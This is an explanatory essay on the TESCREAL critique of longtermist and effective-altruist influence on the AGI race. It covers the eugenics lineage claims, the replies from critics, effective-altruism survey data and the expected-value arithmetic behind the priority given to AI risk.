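# The TESCREAL critique of longtermist funding and the AI risk agenda

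## What the critique says and who makes it

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023 to name what they regard as the worldview behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match or exceed people across most tasks. They argue that these movements and their wealthy backers started the race, keep it going, and draw attention away from the harms AI does now and towards a speculative one, human extinction.

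Their critique covers both people who fear AGI and people who want it as soon as possible. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an AGI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that very unlikely and calls developing AI a moral obligation. He is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI built as fast as possible and regards delay as the main danger, and for a while his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList". In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 essay in Truthdig, Torres argues that the two men disagree about the odds of disaster but share a vision of radical abundance, immortality and a "posthuman" civilisation among the stars. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profit, but treats ideology as an equal part of the explanation.

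### The movements and the terms of the dispute

The letters follow roughly the order in which the movements appeared.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind far beyond their present limits.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had its centre in Max More's Extropy Institute.
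- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technological change will outrun human comprehension, perhaps because AI systems start to improve themselves, and that this "singularity" will transform the world.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it, is the hope that humans will merge with machines, upload their minds to computers, settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe itself.
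- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members try to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the overriding one.

Extropianism has mostly dissolved into its successors, but Torres keeps it in the acronym because it influenced them. The dispute is over whether the seven ideologies belong together, and there is little disagreement about their definitions. Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile reply to the critique, defines transhumanism much as Torres does, and even uses the same example of giving people echolocation.

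AGI is harder to define. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term, and Google DeepMind has proposed a scale of levels. Gebru and Torres see the vagueness itself as a safety problem. Engineers can test a system built for a specific job against that job, but "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety", the two write in an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. They call such a system unscoped, meaning that it has no defined set of uses to test it against.

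An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the dispute is about the second half of this definition, because someone has to decide what those prospects are. Torres takes the term to cover any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia with astronomical numbers of happy digital people. On that reading, working against existential risk means working for that utopia. A person who simply does not want everyone to die can use the term without having such a utopia in mind.

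Two research fields are on opposite sides of this dispute. AI ethics mainly studies the harms that AI systems in use do to people and groups, and AI safety mainly studies misuse, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and loss of control of highly capable AI. The critics use "present harms" to mean the harms that AI ethics studies. Gebru's examples include police accusing the wrong person after a face-recognition error, companies taking artists' work without consent, and the harm done to workers in Kenya who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. One of those workers said he lost his family because of the state he was in after five months of the work.

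### Gebru and Torres

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI research team until the company forced her out in 2020. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her for writing a paper that warned of the financial cost and environmental harm of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and of their tendency to promote racism. Gebru writes on her social media profile that she was also fired for raising awareness of discrimination at work. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI research. She had earlier co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that works to bring more Black people into the field.

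Gebru's objections to effective altruism predate the acronym. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres in July 2023, she recalled an acquaintance who had attended an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier. According to the acquaintance, the investor Peter Thiel gave the keynote and told the audience that AI was the most important thing to work on. The acquaintance explained that even a minute chance of a superintelligent machine wiping people out outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, but she could ignore it at the time because most AI researchers laughed at such talk. By 2023, she said, the people who believed it were at the forefront of the funding, ran some of the largest companies, and were "actually preventing me from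 doing my job."

Torres, by contrast, had been a longtermist for years, starting before the word was coined in 2017. They are a philosopher and historian who wrote *Human Extinction*, a history of Western thought about extinction. In explaining their break with longtermism to Gebru, Torres gave three reasons. First, they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, and the movement's vision of the future came to look impoverished. Second, they had studied population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes containing different numbers of people, and had found longtermism's arguments weaker than they had hoped. Third, they had read about utopian movements that turned violent, and noticed that many had combined a vision of a perfect future with a readiness to let the ends justify the means. Torres still favours long-term thinking about climate change and nuclear waste, but objects to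 the idea that people have a duty to fill the cosmos with as many descendants as possible.

Gebru proposed the collaboration. She wanted to trace how eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, had influenced the pursuit of AGI, and she expected to find an indirect link. Reading Goertzel's work, including an early book on AGI from 2007, persuaded her that the link was direct. Torres brought an insider's knowledge of the literature and of who had belonged to which groups.

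Each time the draft mentioned an influential figure, the two had to list the person's affiliations before they could make their point. Their usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom they describe as a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects the singularity, helped to found longtermism and has close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. Torres suggested replacing the list with a single word, which became the acronym TESCREAL.

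### From a draft to an encyclopedia entry

Gebru had already made part of the case alone in a November 2022 *Wired* essay, "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". DAIR's reading list for the critique, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, still recommends the essay on the movement's role. The acronym followed in 2023, in the draft of the joint paper, and spread long before the paper did. When Torres explained it to Truthdig's readers on 15 June 2023, the *Financial Times* and *Business Insider* had already used or looked into the word. Readers knew the argument only from essays, interviews and posts until April 2024, when the online journal *First Monday* published the paper in volume 29, number 4, as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence".

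Torres also defines "TESCREAList" in two ways in the early essay, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with a link to more than one of its ideologies. The second definition covers far more people, so readers of the critique have to check which one a given accusation relies on.

The paper's abstract puts the eugenic lineage first. Gebru and Torres write that the discriminatory attitudes of twentieth-century eugenicists remain widespread among the builders of AGI. They argue that this results in systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, built by people who are, in the wording on DAIR's site, "using the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". *TESCREAL*, Torres's later entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, gives more room to the origins of the AI companies. Torres notes that other critics of AGI deal with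 its consequences, such as the environmental cost of large models, the theft of intellectual property and the exploitation of workers, while the TESCREAL framework deals with causes, including who founded these companies and why.

Some of the evidence for that causal story comes from the founders. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, crediting Yudkowsky with having "got many of us interested in AGI" and calling him "critical in the decision" to start the company. Torres told the same outlet that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, is "essentially an EA company". Altman's remark is good evidence about how OpenAI began, but much weaker evidence about why it continues now that it has investors to satisfy. The remark also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own purpose, which was to warn people.

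### The argument in six claims

The part of Gebru and Torres's argument about AI risk and its funding has six steps, though they do not number them.

1. The movements form one bundle. They share members, conferences, donors and a picture of the future, so that one may speak of a single worldview with a single history.
2. The bundle's moral arithmetic puts extinction by AI first. If nearly all the people who could ever live will live in the far future, then protecting that future outweighs almost anything one could do for people alive today, and AGI is what most threatens it or best secures it.
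3. Donors who hold this worldview pay for that priority. Gebru thinks the attraction is easy to see: nobody tells a billionaire to give the fortune away to people who need it now, and the billionaire gets to help save humanity.
4. The money shapes what researchers study. In the Truthdig conversation Gebru said that people in her field could once avoid the believers, but now had to deal with them or adopt their view "because that's where the money comes from".
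5. Present harms lose attention. Gebru's example is a CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had come to fear superintelligence, was asked about her concerns over language models and, by her account, called them minuscule beside his own.
6. Companies gain cover. Executives who describe their products as all-powerful advertise them at the same time, and can steer lawmakers towards remote dangers and away from ordinary liability.

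Gebru has lately focused mostly on the last of these. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), broadcast in October after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she called claims of existential risk overblown and said the real issue is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should bind it. She accused Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. Her remedy has changed little since 2023, when she told the Truthdig audience that AI firms do the mundane things all corporations do and that existing agencies can regulate them. She wanted companies to prove where their training data came from, to use people's work only if those people opt in, and to find it harder to exploit labour.

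Gebru objects to more than effective altruist money. In *Timnit Gebru* (2026), Megha Satyanarayana's interview with her for *Scientific American*, she said that research funding must be independent of corporations and the military. Her objection applies to dependence on any powerful funder, so it would still hold if all longtermist donors withdrew.

Defenders of the movements reply that the critique lumps together groups that disagree with one another, and that worry about extinction has not deprived present harms of attention. They add that the history and funding of the people who warn about AI don't determine whether their warnings are true.

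The six claims are logically separable, and few people accept or reject all of them. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute makes an argument close to the sixth, that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse for inaction while today's systems already have profound effects on the people they govern. That argument does not depend on any theory of the seven movements, or on whether the executives believe what they say. Mollie Gleiberman's version of the first claim, in *Effective Altruism*, is narrower because it covers only two of the movements, effective altruism and transhumanism, with longtermism linking them. It is also bolder in one respect, because she calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and describes this as a deliberate strategy by its leaders and funders. A reader could also accept that the seven movements are one, and that their donors have remade a research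 field, and still think the donors are right about the danger.

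## How seven movements are grouped into one, and whether they belong together

Gebru and Torres's claim that the seven movements form one bundle can mean two things. On a weak reading, the movements share people, meeting places and background assumptions, so understanding one of them requires knowing something about the others. On a strong reading, they are a single ideology with a single aim. Torres's early Truthdig essay contains both readings. Torres compares the movements to suburban sprawl, a cluster of towns with no clear borders, which fits the weak reading, but also calls them a single entity that extends from the late 1980s to the present, which fits the strong one.

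The choice between the strong and weak readings matters most for the charge of eugenics. Gebru and Torres connect eugenics to transhumanism, and transhumanism to the other six movements. If the strong reading is right, a charge against transhumanism applies to all seven, but if only the weak reading is right, the critics have to prove the charge again for everyone who is not a transhumanist.

### From eugenics to transhumanism

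Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. According to Anuja Jaiswal's summary of their paper, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in 2025, the first wave began with Francis Galton's work in the wake of Darwin and declined in the 1970s. First-wave eugenicists tried to steer who had children, an approach that would take many generations. "Positive" eugenics meant getting people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, and "negative" eugenics meant stopping people considered unfit from passing on their genes.

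Second-wave eugenicists hope to alter people directly, within a single generation. Torres told the Truthdig audience that this wave responded to new technologies, first the genetic engineering of the 1970s and then the prospect of nanotechnology and AI. Jaiswal says it emerged in the 1990s, when biotechnology had made such changes possible, at least in theory.

Transhumanism links the two waves, and the critics' main example is the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, so he promoted both causes at once. Torres describes the step from eugenics to transhumanism as a short one. If selective breeding could produce the best possible humans, why not go on to create something better than human? Modern transhumanists combined this ambition with the new methods in the late 1980s and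 early 1990s.

Nobody in the dispute denies Huxley's biography. Defenders of transhumanism reply that the old eugenics was evil because it was coercive, and that they reject coercion. Lakshmanan (2018), in *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, reports this defence without accepting it. According to Lakshmanan, Bostrom and fellow bioethicists John Harris and Julian Savulescu identify as "new" eugenicists, who disavow the old beliefs and practices and want individuals, not governments, to decide how to use biotechnology. Lakshmanan objects that they also insist people have obligations in the matter, which is hard to reconcile with free choice. Torres similarly worries that a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice, but mentioned this only in passing in Truthdig and did not argue for it.

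Both sides have a point, because "eugenics" can mean trying to improve human traits or, more narrowly, controlling who may have children. Transhumanism is eugenics only in the wider sense, and most of the horror the word arouses comes from the narrower one.

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it, so if transhumanism has eugenic roots, the first four movements in the acronym all do. The connection is much weaker for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru conceded in the Truthdig conversation that this "REAL" part of the acronym "does not have to be transhumanist", though longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She suggested a different common thread, the utilitarian wish to maximise some quantity of value. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential,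 but added that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

Neither Gebru nor Torres, who coined the term TESCREAL, names a doctrine that all seven movements require. This is a serious problem for the strong reading.

### What the seven are supposed to share

Gebru and Torres group the seven movements by four shared properties, not by doctrine alone. Jaiswal summarises these properties as historical roots and contemporary communities, an eschatology (a story about the final fate of humanity), discriminatory attitudes, and influence.

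The overlap between communities is the easiest of these to check, and Gebru gave it as the reason for having a single acronym. Bostrom, for example, wrote to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main organisation. Torres also points out that Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined the term with reference to transhumanism, and that about a year later he widened the definition to include explicitly utilitarian considerations. This is better evidence than the shared offices, because longtermists use the concept of existential risk to justify work on AI, and that concept began as part of a transhumanist's picture of the future.

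Bostrom's link to cosmism is weaker: he is a close colleague of Ben Goertzel. A larger problem is that one man's membership in six or seven movements proves only that the movements are compatible. Founders are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone who helps start several movements will naturally connect them, while a person who joined one recently, perhaps to give money to a malaria charity, may never have heard of the others.

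Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has made this complaint about himself. On the podcast episode *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka*, he said he had never met a cosmist in his life, though apparently he was great friends with them. Brennan also sees little reason to include cosmism, treats it as a near-synonym for extropianism, and points out that without the C the acronym could be REALEST. These objections to including cosmism are fair, but Habryka's example is weak evidence against grouping the other movements, because he also runs Lighthaven, a former hotel that hosts conferences and workshops for longtermists, rationalists and effective altruists.

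For the second property, eschatology, Torres draws parallels with Christianity. The singularity resembles the Rapture, an AI apocalypse resembles the final judgment, and people who freeze their bodies in the hope of revival (Bostrom has signed up for this) are counting on a resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who wrote a book on technology as religion, told Religion News Service that he sees similar parallels, and he likens the quarrels over AI to skirmishes between sects. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that this is natural and not especially sinister. The parallel fits Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Goertzel rather well, but it is a bad fit for an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets, because that work involves no paradise or end of the world.

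Jaiswal's summary names eight current and former billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies or share their vision of the future, including Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Dustin Moskovitz. Their support is a good reason to study the bundle if it exists, but it isn't evidence that it does, because separate movements can each have wealthy supporters, sometimes the same ones.

### The evidence of discriminatory attitudes

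The remaining property, and the most damaging, is the attitudes of first-wave eugenicists, which Gebru and Torres call "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". Torres presented much of the evidence in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series Torres curated for Truthdig. Truthdig is a progressive site and introduces the series as the history of "a racist techno-utopian ideology rooted in eugenics", so the series is not a neutral inquiry, but readers can check most of its evidence against published texts.

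The best known is Bostrom's email to the Extropian list, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Torres found the email, and Bostrom repudiated it in an apology in January 2023. Torres objects that he apologised for the slur but did not withdraw the claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom then complained on his website of "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what is important. Torres takes this to mean the people upset by the email.

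Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists a kind of genetic decline among the existential risks. Bostrom writes that clever people seem to have fewer children in some places, so over a long period humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Torres's quotation stops there, so readers would not know that Bostrom goes on to set the danger aside. He notes that IQ scores had risen over the past century, that genetic engineering would soon let parents choose greater intelligence for their children, and that evolution is too slow for the problem to matter before other developments make it moot. But parents choosing their children's intelligence is exactly what Gebru and Torres mean by second-wave eugenics. The full passage makes Bostrom seem less similar to Galton, but it strengthens their description of him as a transhumanist.

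In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discusses how greater intelligence might come about, but does not recommend a eugenics programme. He gives selective breeding one paragraph, says that a large-scale eugenics programme would face major political and moral hurdles, and turns to biotechnology because it would work faster.

Torres says that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Jaiswal describes as known for scientific racism. Gebru says that effective altruists more widely have done the same. Torres also points to Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, and reads his 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?* as endorsing infanticide for some disabled babies. Many disabled people find that view abhorrent. But Singer reached it through utilitarian arguments about particular lives, not a plan to improve the population, so the book is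 poor evidence of descent from eugenics, even if it is good evidence of a discriminatory attitude.

A former effective altruist wrote in Vox that leaders of the movement had tested a scorecard for ranking its members. Members would lose points for having an IQ under 120 or for working on global poverty or climate change, and gain points for working on longtermist issues such as AGI safety. This seems to me the most telling item because it concerns how an organisation considered treating people, while most of the others concern what somebody once wrote. However, it rests on one person's account, which describes a test of the scorecard and not its adoption. In 2024 the *Guardian* also reported on a conference at Lighthaven whose speakers included people the newspaper linked to racism and misogyny.

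These examples show that some prominent people hold or have held such views, and that their colleagues put up with it, but not that the views are "pervasive". Showing that would require counting how many members hold them, and preferably comparing the members with other academics or other people in technology. Gebru and Torres chose their examples for being shocking, so adding more would not show how common the views are.

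### A common debate or a common creed

Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. Brennan is a rationalist who lives among Bay Area effective altruists, and *Asterisk*, which published the objection, has ties to effective altruism. Both have as much at stake as Torres, a self-described "ardent apostate" from the movement.

Brennan accepts the weak reading. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything to do with AI policy, but their argument is only possible because they agree on several things that most people have never considered. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI will help determine how it goes, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant,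 who would be less surprised that Republicans and Democrats quarrel than that they agree citizens should vote, may criticise their rulers and should live under the same laws. The explainer would have to start with liberal democracy, and Brennan thinks the TESCREAL concept can help a confused outsider in the same way.

But no one would infer that Republicans and Democrats want the same thing. Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Some people accept the arguments about AI but deny that a larger population of worse-off people can be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Brennan offers no figures for any of this, so at this point both sides of the disagreement rest on an insider's impression.

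Torres compares the disagreements to family disputes, which "can be vicious", they told Religion News Service, even though the members "share most everything else". Brennan partly agrees in the same article, saying that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran, and that many rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen because their views are so close to his. But Brennan does not accept that the remaining difference is small. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to dismantle asteroids to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures its energy, where people would live as immortals.

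Effective altruists and accelerationists can look alike in their hopes for the distant future, which are what Torres compares, but they look like opponents in what they want governments and companies to do this year. The second comparison seems more relevant to explaining the race to build AGI, because a worldview that leads one believer to race and another to demand a halt can't by itself explain the race.

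In their June 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", James Hughes and Eli Sennesh argue from the left that Gebru and Torres lump together philosophies with incompatible tenets and link them the way conspiracy theorists do. They also argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They share some of the critics' complaints about the ideas and the rich men who promote them, but want the left to have its own futurism. The essay appeared on the blog of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes directs and co-founded with Bostrom in 2004. Hughes and Sennesh still held their view in November 2025, and they discussed what they think is wrong with the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

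Their point about incompatible doctrines weakens the strong reading but doesn't refute it, because large religions also contain contradictory doctrines. Calling the critique a conspiracy theory goes too far. A conspiracy theory needs a secret plan, and Gebru and Torres work mostly from books, mailing lists and memberships that the people concerned have made public. Brennan makes a milder and better version of the complaint, saying that Torres disapproves of effective altruists for fundraising, advising governments and coaching people on how to talk to journalists, even though every social movement does these things.

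*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a joke post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the bundling method to the critics themselves. It traces their suspicion of technology and progress to ideas that have in many cases belonged to the political right for centuries. Its author agrees with a reader that it works better as "a bit of a sophisticated troll". Still, if the method can link Gebru and Torres to the old right, shared ancestry is weak evidence of shared beliefs, since most ideas have some disreputable ancestors.

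Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, wrote to Religion News Service in 2026 that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. He added that if scholars have not engaged with it seriously, that is because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the concept is relatively new and increasingly used. They said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be a bit upset about a movement so dangerous, powerful and often racist.

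That defends the tone but leaves Lazar's historical objection unanswered. The scientists who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s hoped to reproduce every aspect of human intelligence in a machine, decades before the Extropians. Gebru herself told the Truthdig audience that researchers such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio developed deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, for decades without belonging to the bundle, and that their field merged with it only when companies like DeepMind and OpenAI hired from both. She also noted that other writers have found eugenicist undertones in AI going back to its founders. If those writers are right, the undertones are older than the organised movements, and the bundle explains less about AI than she and Torres suppose.

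### What the members believe

Surveys are a better guide to a movement's beliefs than anecdotes from either side, and effective altruists have surveyed themselves for years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close links to the movement, runs the annual EA Survey with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its figures are therefore produced by insiders and cover only people who chose to respond.

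*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that respondents rated AI risks and global health and poverty highest. About 70% rated each a top or near-top priority, with 35% giving AI the highest rating and 30% giving it to global health. If the same people rated both causes, these shares imply that at least two in five put both at or near the top. Climate change divided respondents much more. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that more than a third put it near the top, while about as many thought it should receive little or no funding.

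A person can worry about AI without being a longtermist, so Rethink Priorities has also asked about longtermism directly, using a rather strong statement of it. More respondents agreed than disagreed, but the answers had two peaks. The movement seems to contain one group that tends to accept the view and another that tends to reject it, rather than being mildly longtermist throughout. Agreement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while belief in the future value of digital minds rose slightly. In a separate survey of effective altruists, about 35% disagreed that the movement's recent shift towards longtermism was good, while 30% agreed.

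The samples are reasonably large, with between 2,964 and 3,143 people rating each cause in an earlier round, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*. For Rethink Priorities' *Time preferences for impact in the EA community*, respondents had to weigh benefits at different times while ignoring how tractable the problems were. The researchers warn that people may have found the question hard and might answer differently if tractability were included. The figures also do not cover rationalists as a separate group or count transhumanists, though both are central to the dispute. The question about digital minds comes closest to measuring transhumanism, but a person could value such minds without wanting to become a digital mind.

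Even so, the numbers are hard to reconcile with a single ideology. If some effective altruists accept longtermism and others reject it, then even the last two movements in the acronym, effective altruism and longtermism, do not share a creed, and neither do all seven.

The critics have a partly good reply. Torres wrote in the Truthdig essay that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, but that the most influential figures often champion them. Globaia similarly writes, in a digest of the joint paper, that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of them, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection. This version of the claim is about the people at the top, so a survey of ordinary members cannot refute it. The surveys even provide some support for it. Moss and Schmiess found in an earlier round that support for longtermist causes rises with engagement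 in the movement, and in 2024 high engagement was the strongest predictor of which causes people favoured. The people who run the organisations and advise the donors may well be more longtermist than those who attend local meetings.

The evidence supports the weak reading. It comes close to supporting the strong reading for a few leaders, especially Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but not for the movements as a whole. Critics can therefore fairly describe Bostrom's idea of existential risk as transhumanist in origin and ask how far he and people like him set the direction for everyone else. But the inclusion of effective altruism in the acronym is not enough to justify accusing an effective altruist of eugenics.

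## From the number of future people to the priority of AI risk

Even when people share a worldview, it does not by itself determine where they send their money. The critics trace those funding choices to moral arithmetic that weighs everyone who might ever live against the people alive today. Longtermists argue this way in print, though they disagree about how far to take it. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote that he prefers to promote weak longtermism because he is more confident in it. Weak longtermism makes future generations *a* key priority rather than *the* key priority. The arithmetic that Torres attacks belongs to strong longtermism.

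### From stars to bednets

The arithmetic uses expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied this to the settlement of space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros), that an advanced civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations per second. On these assumptions, the supercluster could support about 10^38 simulated lives a century. Even with only biological people, ten billion to a star, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing more than ten trillion possible lives.

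Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than building technology as fast as possible, though the argument can look like a case for speed. His reason is that a delay loses only a few years out of billions, while extinction loses all of them. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The arithmetic therefore doesn't explain well why anyone would race to build AGI, though a longtermist might still race for another reason, such as fear that a more careless rival will get there first.

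In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) turned the argument into a comparison of ways to spend money. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the near future. The far future starts roughly a century from now. Their near-future benchmark is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

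Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10^24, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds. They also try 10^18 and 10^14, the last of which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives a century. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen, lowering the risk by one in 100,000. They make similar estimates for strengthening health systems against pandemics and for finding the remaining large asteroids.

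| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100: AI safety | Pandemics | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 |
| 10^14 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

Only AI safety exceeds the bednets' 0.025 in every row, but it has the weakest evidence. The asteroid estimate starts from sky surveys with known costs. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on cost-effectiveness, so they rely on surveys of experts and their own judgement. All three causes look good if the future population is large, but AI ranks first because of these judgements.

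### Torres's version

In Truthdig, Torres gave a much larger number, 10^58 possible people in the accessible universe, and compared it with the 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional poverty today. By this reasoning, anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should concentrate on future people.

Suppose some action would lower the probability of extinction by 10^-40, a change far too small for anyone to detect. With 10^58 lives at stake, the action is worth 10^18 expected lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. A donor who took this calculation literally would have to choose that action over one certain to save a billion people.

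Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". For Torres, the phrase shows how a cosmic perspective leads people to trivialise any harm short of extinction. The phrase comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which argues that people handle such risks badly because they learned by trial and error, from wars and plagues that humanity could survive. Bostrom calls these events tragic for the people affected, but claims that they did not significantly change the total of human suffering or happiness, or determine the fate of the species. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that a risk humanity could endure may still be unacceptable.

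The context makes Bostrom sound less callous, but Torres's point remains. The Second World War counts as a small disaster if one measures disasters by their effect on the total over all time, and strong longtermists propose using something like that total to decide where money should go.

### Counting only the living

The result changes if one counts only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then save about 8 million lives in expectation, which would justify an enormous effort. Cutting it by one in a billion would save about 8, as many as $32,000 spent on bednets would. So concern about AI depends on longtermism only if the achievable reductions in that probability are tiny.

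Greaves and MacAskill's own figures put AI safety near the point where it would beat bednets without counting future people. If $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, it saves 80,000 expected lives among people now living. That is $12,500 a life, about three times the cost with bednets. But these figures assume a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, which Greaves and MacAskill chose to be highly conservative. If the risk is 1% and the money removes the same proportion of it, the cost falls to $1,250 a life, which is less than with bednets. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether money can prevent it.

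Bostrom had already reached a similar conclusion in 2003. He wrote that if existing people have no realistic chance of living to enjoy the settled cosmos, then existential risk is a "very important but not completely dominating concern" for someone who counts only those people, in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A case against strong longtermism* reports a similar argument by Eli Lifland. He thinks that if we don't count future generations, reducing existential risk is not much more effective than the best ways of helping people now, so longtermism may be necessary to justify *focusing* on it. A high enough estimate of the risk would also justify that focus.

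### The reasons advocates give

Brennan says that no significant number of people argue from tiny probabilities. People who worry about AI generally expect it soon, and they do not reorganise their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. However, the acquaintance who told Gebru about Thiel's keynote made the tiny-probability argument to her.

The argument has also appeared in print. The forum post *Help me understand this expected value calculation* quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom calculates the value of reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". He assigns a 1% chance to an estimate of 10^52 future lives and values the reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives. The poster could not reproduce this result because multiplying the figures gives ten billion times more than Bostrom states. Perhaps few people worry about AI because of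 such numbers, but the argument Gebru describes is real.

The best-known advocates mostly give a simpler reason. Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists and effective altruists, wrote in deliberately inflammatory terms that if you are under about 50, AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 present lives, which charities could save for about $30 million. He doubts that longtermists are asking for $30 million to reduce the risk by only one in a million, since that much money could probably reduce it by much more. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise describes effective altruists' worries about AI as concern about "large, short-term risks". Yudkowsky regards doom as nearly certain, so his case does not rely on tiny probabilities.

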